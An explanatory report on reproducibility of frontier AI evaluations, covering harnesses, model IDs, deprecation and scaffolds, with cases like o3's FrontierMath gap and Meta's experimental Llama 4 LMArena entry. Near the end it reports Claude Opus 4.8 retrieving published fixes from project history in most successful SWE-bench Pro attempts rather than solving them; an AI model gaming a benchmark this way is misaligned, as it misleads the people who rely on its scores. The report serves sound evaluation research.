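# What a Frontier AI Developer Must Disclose for Outsiders to Re-run Its Evaluations

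## How an evaluation score is produced and what re-running it takes

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run evaluations on their own models. An evaluation is a test that follows a stated procedure and produces a score or a finding. Developers publish the results in launch announcements and in system cards, the documents released with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks, called items, that different groups run on different models to compare them.

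People outside the company rely on these scores, and some want to check them. The most direct check is a re-run, which means running the same evaluation on the same model under the stated settings. An outsider needs more than the names of the model and the benchmark to do this, because producing a score involves many smaller choices.

### One item from start to finish

GPQA Diamond is a simple evaluation, with 198 science questions that each have four possible answers. In December 2024, at the launch event for its reasoning model o3, OpenAI showed a prompt that asked a model to write a program for running this test. *Live blog* (Willison, 2024) records that the program had to download the questions, shuffle the four options, ask for the answer in a fixed format, mark the reply by matching a text pattern, retry failed calls and print the accuracy. A program that feeds test items to a model,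 collects its outputs and scores them is called a harness.

The harness begins by placing the item in a template to make a prompt. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four popular evaluation libraries and found four different templates for GPQA Diamond. Two of the four ask the model to think step by step, and some add a system message, a standing instruction placed ahead of the question. The order of the answer options also has to be chosen. If they are shuffled, a second run can reproduce the order by using the same seed, a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random choices.

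Next the harness sends the prompt to a model, usually over the internet through the provider's programming interface (API). The request names either a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model whose identifier usually includes a date, or an alias, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. The model then writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a range of likely continuations. The sampling parameters include temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens, and a cap on the length of the output. Some providers return a system fingerprint with the response, a code that identifies the serving configuration that produced it.

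On a plain multiple-choice test, these settings may matter little. The four libraries have default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. But when Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged only from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance with 198 questions. On other tests, one setting can lower a score drastically. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, one of which cut off the model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it hit a line break early and returned nothing. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

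The company that serves the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI ran the same open-weight models through several providers and got different scores. Some providers cut responses short. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem before answering, did not reach the provider correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

Some items, such as fixing a bug in a large program, require more than a single reply. For these, a model needs a scaffold, which is code that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

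A grader, which may be a rule, a person or another model, then decides whether the output is correct. OpenAI's demonstration used a rule that looked for the word "Answer" and a letter. Such a strict rule marks an answer wrong if the model picks the right option but phrases it differently. Berriche and colleagues found that changing the rule for extracting the answer could move a score by as much as 79.7 points, although the median effect was 1.3 points.

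Finally, the harness averages the marks, and someone has to decide how to treat items that received no answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports an extreme case in which o3, at high reasoning effort, answered only 37 of 100 visual puzzles and got 82% of those right. If the missing 63 are counted as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the puzzles, kept the result off its leaderboard.

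Berriche and colleagues write an evaluation score as a nested function, S = A(E(I(m, P(D)))). D is the dataset, P is the way the prompt presents it, I is the procedure by which the model m generates outputs, E is the extraction and scoring of answers, and A is the averaging. A headline such as "model X scored 65% on GPQA Diamond" specifies m and D but not P, I, E or A. A harness can record all four in a log, which saves a run's settings, prompts, outputs, tool calls and scores item by item.

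### Re-scoring, re-running and explaining a difference

How much of that record an outsider needs depends on the job. The least demanding job is re-scoring, which means grading the original outputs again without running the model. It requires the saved outputs, the correct answers and the grader, but not access to the model. That is one reason *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) urges evaluators always to publish outputs. The paper reports that at least hundreds of studies became impossible to reproduce when OpenAI retired its model code-davinci-002 in January 2024. Anyone who has a retired model's outputs can still recalculate its scores.

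If the grader is a fixed rule, re-scoring the same outputs is exact, and any change in the score comes from a change in the grading. A model used as the grader adds some noise of its own. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes repeating the same grading on the same answers. The total moved by about a point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. That much variation could be acceptable for checking the headline number, but not for checking individual verdicts.

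Re-running an evaluation requires the exact model snapshot, the test items, the harness and its version, the sampling parameters, the grader, and any seeds or scaffold. Prompts printed in a paper do not replace the code. Biderman and colleagues warn that such prompts are often wrong, or hard to match to what the program sent, because authors tidy them up for human readers. Even a faithful re-run will seldom produce the same score, because outputs vary by chance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of one unchanged 95-task test.

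Re-scoring saved answers is not always enough to correct an evaluation, as Epoch AI found in January 2026 when it fixed two faulty problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of hundreds of original and very hard mathematics problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader, so staff regraded the saved solutions and credited five models with a correct answer. The other problem had an error in its wording. Regrading could not fix this because the saved solutions answered the faulty version, so Epoch AI ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%.

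Explaining why two parties got different results is the hardest task. It requires the records of both runs and usually the ability to change one setting at a time. Anthropic claimed a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that evaluation settings caused the difference but could not say which ones, and it noted that evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

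Using the same listed settings is not always enough to reproduce a score. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports results for one small model on three standard evaluation packages with the same nominal settings, including the seed. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages were scoring different things under the same benchmark name. On TruthfulQA, for example, one package compared the probabilities that the model assigned to a fixed set of answers instead of scoring a written answer.

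Gaps this large are unusual. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its independent runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, most of the scores agreed closely. But GPQA is among the simplest evaluations. Scores can differ much more when models use tools and can do large amounts of computation on each item.

### The o3 score on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. The previous best was about 2%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024). OpenAI ran the test itself. It had also paid for the benchmark's development, and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this funding became known only around the time of the announcement. The public version of o3 followed in April 2025.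 On April 18, Epoch AI published its own measurement of that version's score, which Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* (2025) puts at close to 10%.

Epoch AI gave three possible reasons why its result differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold or more test-time compute, which is computation spent while the model works on an answer. OpenAI might also have used the 180 problems in the benchmark's November 2024 version, whereas Epoch AI used 290 problems from the February 2025 version.

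That list omits a fourth candidate, the model itself. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the December preview and lacked the compute available to the preview. On ARC Prize's first set of puzzles, the preview had scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with far more. The public o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

The change of problems can hardly account for the whole drop to 10%, unless chance contributed. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Suppose the larger set kept all the old problems except the ten that Epoch AI had made public, and the same model under the same settings failed every added problem. It would still have scored between 12% and 16%.

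The causes of the rest are harder to separate. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out before the public release that the o3 announcement had included two FrontierMath scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The lower score is close to what Epoch AI later measured. But two different models can get similar scores for unrelated reasons, so the match does not establish that the gap came from compute or scaffolding rather than from the model. Glazer did not know what the higher score represented. He guessed "some combination of extreme compute, tool use, scaffolding, majority vote" and was fairly sure that the public had no way to reach it.

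The smaller o3-mini also had an unexplained gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath when prompted to use a Python tool, and published a chart of results without tools. Epoch AI's own run, at the same high reasoning effort, gave 11%. This time Glazer had the reasoning traces from the high-scoring run. They were extremely long and showed the model catching its own errors and backtracking. This is some evidence that compute caused the gap, but the public did not have the traces.

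The o3 model and its compute changed between December and April, and the scaffold may have changed too. Re-running the public version, however often, could not separate the effects of these changes. An outsider would have needed the preview model, or at least OpenAI's token budget, its scaffold and a log of which problems the model solved and in how many attempts.

These scores are now out of date because Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of the new leaderboards.

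### Who the outsiders are

Epoch AI and ARC Prize are independent evaluators, organizations that test other people's models as their main work or a large part of it. Academics do the same on smaller budgets. Biderman and colleagues observe that running a large evaluation through an API is expensive, and that published outputs also let researchers without much computing power take part. Government institutes test models to inform policy and oversight. Rival developers need to know whether their own scores are comparable with a competitor's.

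These groups need not all receive the same record. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government's innovation department, distinguishes between information evaluators can share with the public, information they can share with trusted bodies such as governments, and information only the system's developer should see. Some test items would help someone make a weapon. Others lose their value once they are public because they enter a later model's training data and make its scores misleading, a problem called contamination. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve FrontierMath problems private, so most outsiders could not re-run that test in full even if they knew every setting.

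Outsiders also need access to the model, however complete the published settings are. SiliconANGLE reported in December 2024 that only a limited number of safety and cybersecurity researchers could use o3. Even if OpenAI had published its whole configuration then, nearly everyone else would have had to wait until April, and would then have received a different model. Biderman and colleagues add that companies have never released many of the models that the field uses as reference points, and that they soon withdraw others. Outsiders can only re-score the existing outputs of those models, and only if the developer has published them.

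## Naming the exact model that was tested

Outsiders with access to a model still need to know which version to request. Launch announcements use product names such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a provider may run several versions under one name over time. To re-run an evaluation, outsiders need the model ID that the evaluator's harness sent to the API. That ID has to refer to one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a model with new weights is a different model even if the name stays the same.

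### Dated names, undated names and aliases

Providers used to mark many snapshots with a date, as in Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 or OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07. Many newer IDs have no date, and their format doesn't show whether they are snapshots or aliases. For example, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped dates from its IDs with the 4.6 generation, but it gives any new version a new ID rather than updating the weights or configuration behind an existing one.

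OpenAI's model names are harder to interpret. Its documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one ID, gpt-6-astra, and labels it the default snapshot. But OpenAI also uses undated names as aliases. For example, its *Changelog* describes gpt-5.6 as an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol. If OpenAI later adds a dated version of Astra, gpt-6-astra could become an alias too. Reporting the date of the run along with the ID helps readers tell which version was tested.

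Google divides its Gemini IDs into stable, preview, latest and experimental names. It says the models behind stable names, such as gemini-3.6-flash, "usually don't change", which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's. A "latest" name is an alias that moves to a new model with every release. Google's release notes show that gemini-flash-latest switched to gemini-3-flash-preview on January 21, 2026 and to gemini-3.5-flash on May 19. Someone who tested gemini-flash-latest in April and again in June would have tested two different models.

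An alias and a test date can identify the snapshot if the provider publishes when it moved the alias, but the published timing may be approximate. In 2025 Anthropic moved its aliases "typically within a week" of releasing a new snapshot, according to its *Models overview*, so a test from that week could have used either version.

Outside researchers also fail to record versions. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested whether four models treat people differently by race and gender in hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. They collected 7,909 decisions and found a small effect in hiring, at most about a third of the standard deviation of the noise between repeated calls. They acknowledge that the software that called the models recorded a model tier but no pinned version. A tier can cover many models. Anthropic's "opus" line, for example, includes both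 Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If a re-run under the same tier found no effect, nobody could tell whether the model had changed or the original effect had been chance.

### What the ID leaves open

Even a true snapshot ID identifies little beyond the weights. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the ID and weights stay the same, and that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. A safety classifier, which is a separate program that screens requests or replies, can block an answer that the model would have given. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, gives a similar warning about model services in general.

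Outsiders cannot restore an old serving configuration, but the evaluator can record the date and platform of the run. The platform matters because several companies may serve the same weights, each with its own infrastructure and model ID. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 is claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on Anthropic's own API and claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud.

The ID doesn't specify a system prompt either. Evaluators who use an API normally write their own, so they can print it in full or state that there was none. In an app such as ChatGPT, the provider adds a system prompt and may keep it secret. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, asks for a dated snapshot in place of the alias gpt-5-chat-latest, to keep published results reproducible. Under this proposal, the provider's system prompt could remain secret as long as the snapshot's behavior did not change. That would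 let an outsider repeat a test, since the provider would apply the same prompt both times, but it would not be enough to explain why two models got different scores.

An app may also set how much a model reasons or determine which model answers. 9to5Mac reports that after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT could answer quickly or reason more deeply depending on the request. A score from questions typed into ChatGPT could therefore mix quick answers with more deeply reasoned ones. Through the API, an evaluator can request one specific snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, and choose the reasoning effort.

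Tools can change a score even more directly. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra supports tools including web search, a code interpreter, a command line on OpenAI's servers and control of a computer. A model with web search may find a benchmark's published answers, and one with a code interpreter can calculate instead of estimating. API users choose which tools to turn on, but apps may turn some on by default, so "GPT-6 Astra" could refer to quite different systems in two reports.

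The name of a packaged agent is even less specific, because the model it runs on can change. Google released antigravity-preview-09-2026, an agent that writes code and browses the web, in September 2026. In November it made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model for its Antigravity agent, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements. A report on that agent has to name the model as well, because the date in the agent's ID doesn't identify which model was used.

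For a test through an API, then, a report should state these details separately from the snapshot ID:

- the platform and the dates of the run
- the full system prompt, or the fact that there was none
- every tool that the model could use
- the safety filters that were active, as far as the evaluator knows, and how many replies they blocked

A report needs to state separately how requests were routed to a model only if the evaluator used an alias, an app or a product that selects a model. If the evaluator tested an app, the report should also give the app's settings and the user's subscription plan. Even with these details, a later re-run may fail because the provider can change the app at any time. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state both the exact model version and the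 safeguards that were active.

### Models without a public ID

Some evaluations use a model that outsiders cannot request, because developers often start testing before training ends. These early tests use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and the released model may come from a later checkpoint.

Developers also test versions that they have trained not to refuse, often called helpful-only models. These tests help estimate what a model could do for someone who found a way around its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point out that if a developer reports results only for the version with safeguards, the model can appear less dangerous than it would be once people find ways around them. But if the developer published an ID that anyone could use to run the helpful-only version, everyone would have access to the model without its safeguards.

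A model can have a public name without being publicly available. Claude Mythos Preview had an ID, but Anthropic offered the model by invitation only, for defensive cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Models overview*. Developers can sometimes name less restricted versions. In November 2026 Google made gemini-4-neon-cyber-permissive generally available to its cloud customers, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The name suggests looser limits on cybersecurity tasks, and a report on that version could give its ID.

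If a model has no public ID, its developer can still publish an internal name with a timestamp. Outsiders couldn't use it to call the model, but they could see whether two results in a system card came from the same checkpoint. The developer could also find the right weights if someone questioned a result a year later.

Publishing a hash of the weights would make the record more trustworthy. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. An auditor with access to the stored weights could recompute the hash to confirm that those weights were the ones tested. Morla and colleagues similarly publish a commitment that lets a third party audit the hidden test items in their benchmark without seeing them.

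The developer should also explain how the tested model relates to the released one, because readers naturally assume that a score belongs to the product with the same name. The tested model could have the same weights, come from an earlier point in the same training run, or have been trained separately. OpenAI confirmed how the released o3 related to the preview about four months after the preview's scores appeared.

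The developer can run the tested and released versions on the same test and publish both scores, since knowing how the versions are related doesn't show how far their scores would differ. Outsiders can then re-run the test on the released version. If they get the developer's score, they have some reason to trust that the developer followed its stated procedure. This also gives some indirect support for the tested version's score, which they cannot check.

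A comparison like this may not hold for another test. A helpful-only model might match the released one on mathematics, where neither refuses, yet score far higher on questions about dangerous pathogens, which the released model declines to answer. The comparison is therefore most useful if it comes from the same evaluation or a very similar one. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a highly detailed report may not allow outsiders to replicate every result, because the model, scaffold or evaluation may be private.

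### The Llama 4 Maverick submission

In April 2025, Meta published a score for one version of a model while releasing another under nearly the same name. The score came from LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5. Its announcement included an LMArena score of 1417, which put Maverick in second place. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which the small print under a chart described as optimized for conversation. LMArena listed this version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but the weights Meta released were from a different version.

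Meta had supplied something close to a timestamped internal name, but it had not made clear how the experimental version differed from the released one, or how many places on the leaderboard the difference accounted for.

Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customized to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental version often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena also said it would update its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible, and it added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where that version ranked 32nd.

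LMArena could settle the question quickly because the released weights were public and it ran the test itself. If Meta had kept both versions private, outsiders could have relied only on the small print.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena in the lead-up to the Llama 4 release. When a developer tests many versions and publishes the best score, that score is likely to be partly due to luck, even if the report names the model correctly. The developer should therefore report how many versions it tested as well as which one the score belongs to.

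### How long a snapshot stays available

A snapshot ID allows a re-run only while someone still serves the model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Counting from the dates in their IDs, Claude Opus 4.1 was available for a year and Claude Opus 3 for about 22 months. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, should remain available until at least November 9, 2027.

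According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI usually gives longer notice but can retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Google has replaced its recent models much faster. It released gemini-3.7-flash on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 it was sending requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash.

| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
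| Claude API | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with an error |
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialized variants; previews may get about 2 weeks | The model is no longer accessible |
| Gemini API | At least 2 weeks for preview models; about 4 weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro | They fail, or go to a newer model |

An outsider who gets an error at least knows that the model is gone. Rerouting is worse for a re-run, because the harness may finish normally and report a score for the wrong model. Releasebot reports that requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since December 1, 2026, and that requests for gemini-4-argon will go to gemini-4-carbon from December 15. On Google Cloud, however, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. This difference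 between Google's services is another reason to record the platform.

Several of the disputed scores from earlier models are already difficult or impossible to re-run:

- Anthropic retired the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, so outsiders can no longer use its API to investigate the gap between Anthropic's GPQA Diamond score and Epoch AI's.
- OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o3-mini and December 11, 2026 for the public version of o3, the two models with unexplained gaps on FrontierMath.
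- Claude Opus 4.5, whose SWE-bench Pro score varied with the scaffold, will leave the Claude API on January 22, 2027.

Some models may remain available after these dates. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they operate, so a model may last longer there. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. That could help a well-funded evaluator, but probably not an academic who wants to repeat one test.

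Outsiders cannot check the original result by testing the recommended replacement, because it is a different model. For example, Anthropic now recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a score from Sonnet 5.5 cannot show whether the 2024 result was right.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to something they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving model weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has given no date. Preserved weights make a re-run possible in principle, but someone still has to load them onto suitable hardware and give the evaluator access. Until a retired model is publicly available again, only Anthropic can run the test or arrange for an auditor to do so.

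Outsiders don't depend on the developer in this way when a model's weights are downloadable. Anyone who saved a copy of Llama 4 Maverick can run the released version, whatever Meta does next. But the experimental version that came second on LMArena was never available to download.

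## The harness, its version and the test environment

Besides knowing which model to request, outsiders need the program that sent it the questions, because "we ran MMLU" identifies only the questions. When a model works as an agent, the computer it works on is also part of the test.

### Three open harnesses

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the lm-evaluation-harness, or lm-eval. The program defines each benchmark as a task, usually in a short configuration file. Biderman and colleagues, who built it, divide a task into a data source, a template that turns items into prompts, a type of output to request, and rules for processing and scoring that output. The template can put solved examples (few-shot examples) before the question. The program can let the model write an answer, or it can record the probability the model assigns to each of several supplied answers. If the model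 writes an answer, the program uses extraction rules to search the text for it. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) can first remove some models' reasoning from the text.

Each task has a version number, which the maintainers raise when they change the task in a way that affects scores. But code outside the task file can also change a prompt. In version 0.4.6, for example, EleutherAI changed how the harness handles separators between parts of a prompt when applying a model's chat format, which particularly affected multiple-choice tasks. A report therefore needs to state the versions of both the harness and the task.

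Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models created *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, which divides an evaluation into scenarios, adaptation and metrics. A scenario supplies the items. Adaptation turns them into prompts by setting the instructions, the few-shot examples and the answer format. The metrics cover accuracy and other properties, such as bias and toxicity. HELM's sample command runs GPT-2 on MMLU's philosophy questions and stops after ten, so a reader who knows only the scenario's name can't tell how many items the model answered.

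HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain it when they have time, and it will get no new features. According to the policy, scenarios may break as outside APIs change. Someone who re-runs an old HELM evaluation may have to repair the code first, and should then publish the repair.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created Inspect. An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. According to the institute's *Inspect* documentation, the simplest solver calls the model once, while others add prompting steps, self-critique or a whole agent scaffold. Inspect can also run model-written code in a sandbox, isolated from the evaluator's own computer. The institute says METR, an independent evaluator, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

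| Harness | Maintainer | Main parts | Recent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | Task (data, prompt template, output type, scoring) and model | 0.4.12, May 11, 2026 |
| HELM | Stanford CRFM, with volunteers | Scenario, adaptation, metrics | 0.5.16, April 30, 2026 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Dataset, solver, scorer, sandbox | At least 0.3.285 by November 23, 2026 |

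The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten releases of Inspect in September 2026 alone. Many users also install Inspect Evals, a separate collection of ready-made evaluations that the nonprofit Generality Labs maintains. *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) accepts any version of Inspect from 0.3.285 onward. Two people who install it a month apart may therefore run it on different versions of Inspect.

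Harnesses also contain bugs. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 bug reports, feature requests and questions from users of 57 harnesses. Scoring errors accounted for 8.3%, well behind missing features and poor documentation. But users may overlook a scoring error more easily than a crash, because it may shift the score only a little. Only 8.8% of the harnesses could alert users when a score dropped between runs.

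### The three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used lm-eval to run the leaderboard. To find the cause, its staff tested eight models with three programs: code based on the benchmark creators' own, HELM, and lm-eval as it stood in January 2023.

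The prompts differed slightly. For example, lm-eval left out an opening line that named the subject. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes larger differences in the scoring:

- The creators' code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model was more likely to write something else.
- HELM had the model write its answer, so any output other than the correct letter was wrong.
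- lm-eval compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it.

| Model | Creators' code | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The choice of program changed the ranking. LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B with the creators' code but 3.9 points lower with lm-eval. GPT-NeoX-20B scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing in two of the programs, and 8 points above it in lm-eval.

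Contributors then rewrote lm-eval's version of MMLU to match the creators' code, so "MMLU in lm-eval" could mean either the old method or the new one. Hugging Face avoided this ambiguity by publishing the commits it had used for lm-eval and HELM. A commit is a saved state of a program's code, identified by a hash.

Disclosing the harness commit isn't always enough for outsiders to reproduce a score. In Hugging Face's *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, a user who wanted to reproduce the leaderboard asked for its commit and received it. The user's run of LLaMA-7B scored 35.6%, but the leaderboard had shown 38.3%. The user may have had different settings or software libraries, or the displayed score may have come from an older commit.

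Similar gaps appeared between developers' scores and those from outside tests. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites a Gemini model that scored 71.8% in Google's paper and 65.22% in an outside study, both with five examples in the prompt. CRFM complained that developers often described their prompts too briefly for anyone to recreate them.

Scores can differ as much within a single program. Biderman and colleagues used lm-eval to run ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, in two ways. In the "cloze" style, the prompt contained only the question, and the program compared the probabilities of the possible answers. In the "MMLU style", the prompt also listed the options, and the program compared the probabilities of their letters. Mistral-7B's score rose from 50.1% in the cloze style to 72.4% in the MMLU style, while Falcon-7B's fell from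 40.2% to 25.9%. Switching between styles takes a two-line edit to a configuration file.

The 95% confidence intervals extended about three points either side of each score, so chance in the selection of questions cannot explain these changes. A reader who compared one model's cloze score with another's MMLU-style score could not have detected the mismatch from the intervals. Biderman and colleagues advise evaluators to publish their code and exact prompts with a link to the commit, to disclose how much they tuned the prompts, and to avoid copying scores from other papers unless they can confirm that the same code produced them.

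### Recent differences between harnesses

The models in those tests are old, and prompt wording usually matters less for current reasoning models on simple benchmarks, as Epoch AI found with GPQA Diamond. But a harness also selects the items, sends the requests and calculates the results, and recent work has found large differences in each of these steps.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026), a project that converts results from many harnesses into a common format, repeated fourteen HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On Entity Matching, where the model judges whether two product listings describe the same thing, the two sets of results had no items in common. Both runs had used the same HELM recipe, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so HELM selected different examples. The re-run could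 have produced a plausible score despite using entirely different questions. Publishing a list of item IDs, or a hash of each item, would expose the mismatch.

On a reasoning benchmark, the official outputs of the model Pythia were empty and scored zero. In the local run, the model produced answers, a few of which were correct. A fault in serving the model had caused the official score of zero.

Programs can also use the same name for different calculations. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total loss on the text and N is the text's length. One common script counts the length in tokens, while lm-eval can count it in words. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, although the total loss was identical. The conversion between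 the two varies by model, because models split words into tokens differently. The two figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama-2-7B, compared with 1.05 for OPT-6.7B.

A model's score can also depend on which API the evaluator uses to send it requests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, when evaluators use its newer Responses API instead of the older ChatCompletions format. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and the ChatCompletions format on tau-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated user. Both companies have an interest in showing their models at their best, but outsiders still have reason to ask which API a developer used.

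### Scaffolds

In agent tests, Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The best scaffolds may differ much less from each other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, Snorkel AI lists scores of 84.7%, 83.1% and 82.2% for GPT-5.5 in three scaffolds. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the results don't establish which scaffold is best. But all three entries come from the top ten of a leaderboard, where weak scaffolds would not appear.

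A scaffold's effect on accuracy can depend on the model, so readers cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. Batzner and colleagues compared Claude Code and CORE-Agent as scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard. Relative to CORE-Agent, Claude Code substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's, and it cost less with both.

Evaluators who want to compare models can give them all a simple standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent. Those who want to know the most a model can do need a leading product such as Claude Code, which is harder to reproduce. Because any update can change the product's prompts and tools, the report should give the product's version and any settings the evaluator changed. Even then, some settings may remain unknown. Epoch AI notes that some agent tools set or change a model's reasoning effort in ways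 evaluators can't see or correct.

If the scaffold is the developer's own code, a commit can identify it. The code should include the system prompt, each tool's description, the rule for ending an attempt and the method for shortening overlong conversations. A tool's description is part of the prompt, so rewording it can change how the model uses the tool.

### Containers and network access

An agent needs files and software to work on. Evaluators usually provide them in a container, an isolated environment that starts from a saved image of an operating system, programs and files. Using the same image should give every model the same starting point.

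Terminal-Bench 2.0 specified prebuilt images for this reason, but its tasks could still change because agents had internet access. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that its maintainers had to fix 28 of the 89 tasks. In nine, something outside the image had changed after they built the benchmark. Eight others didn't provide enough computing resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Most of the model and scaffold combinations the maintainers tested scored higher on the corrected version, 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1%.

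Network access can also let an agent find the answer. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects, whose later versions may contain the fix. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an agent audit records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts and found that in 63% of the successful ones the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed each project's history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

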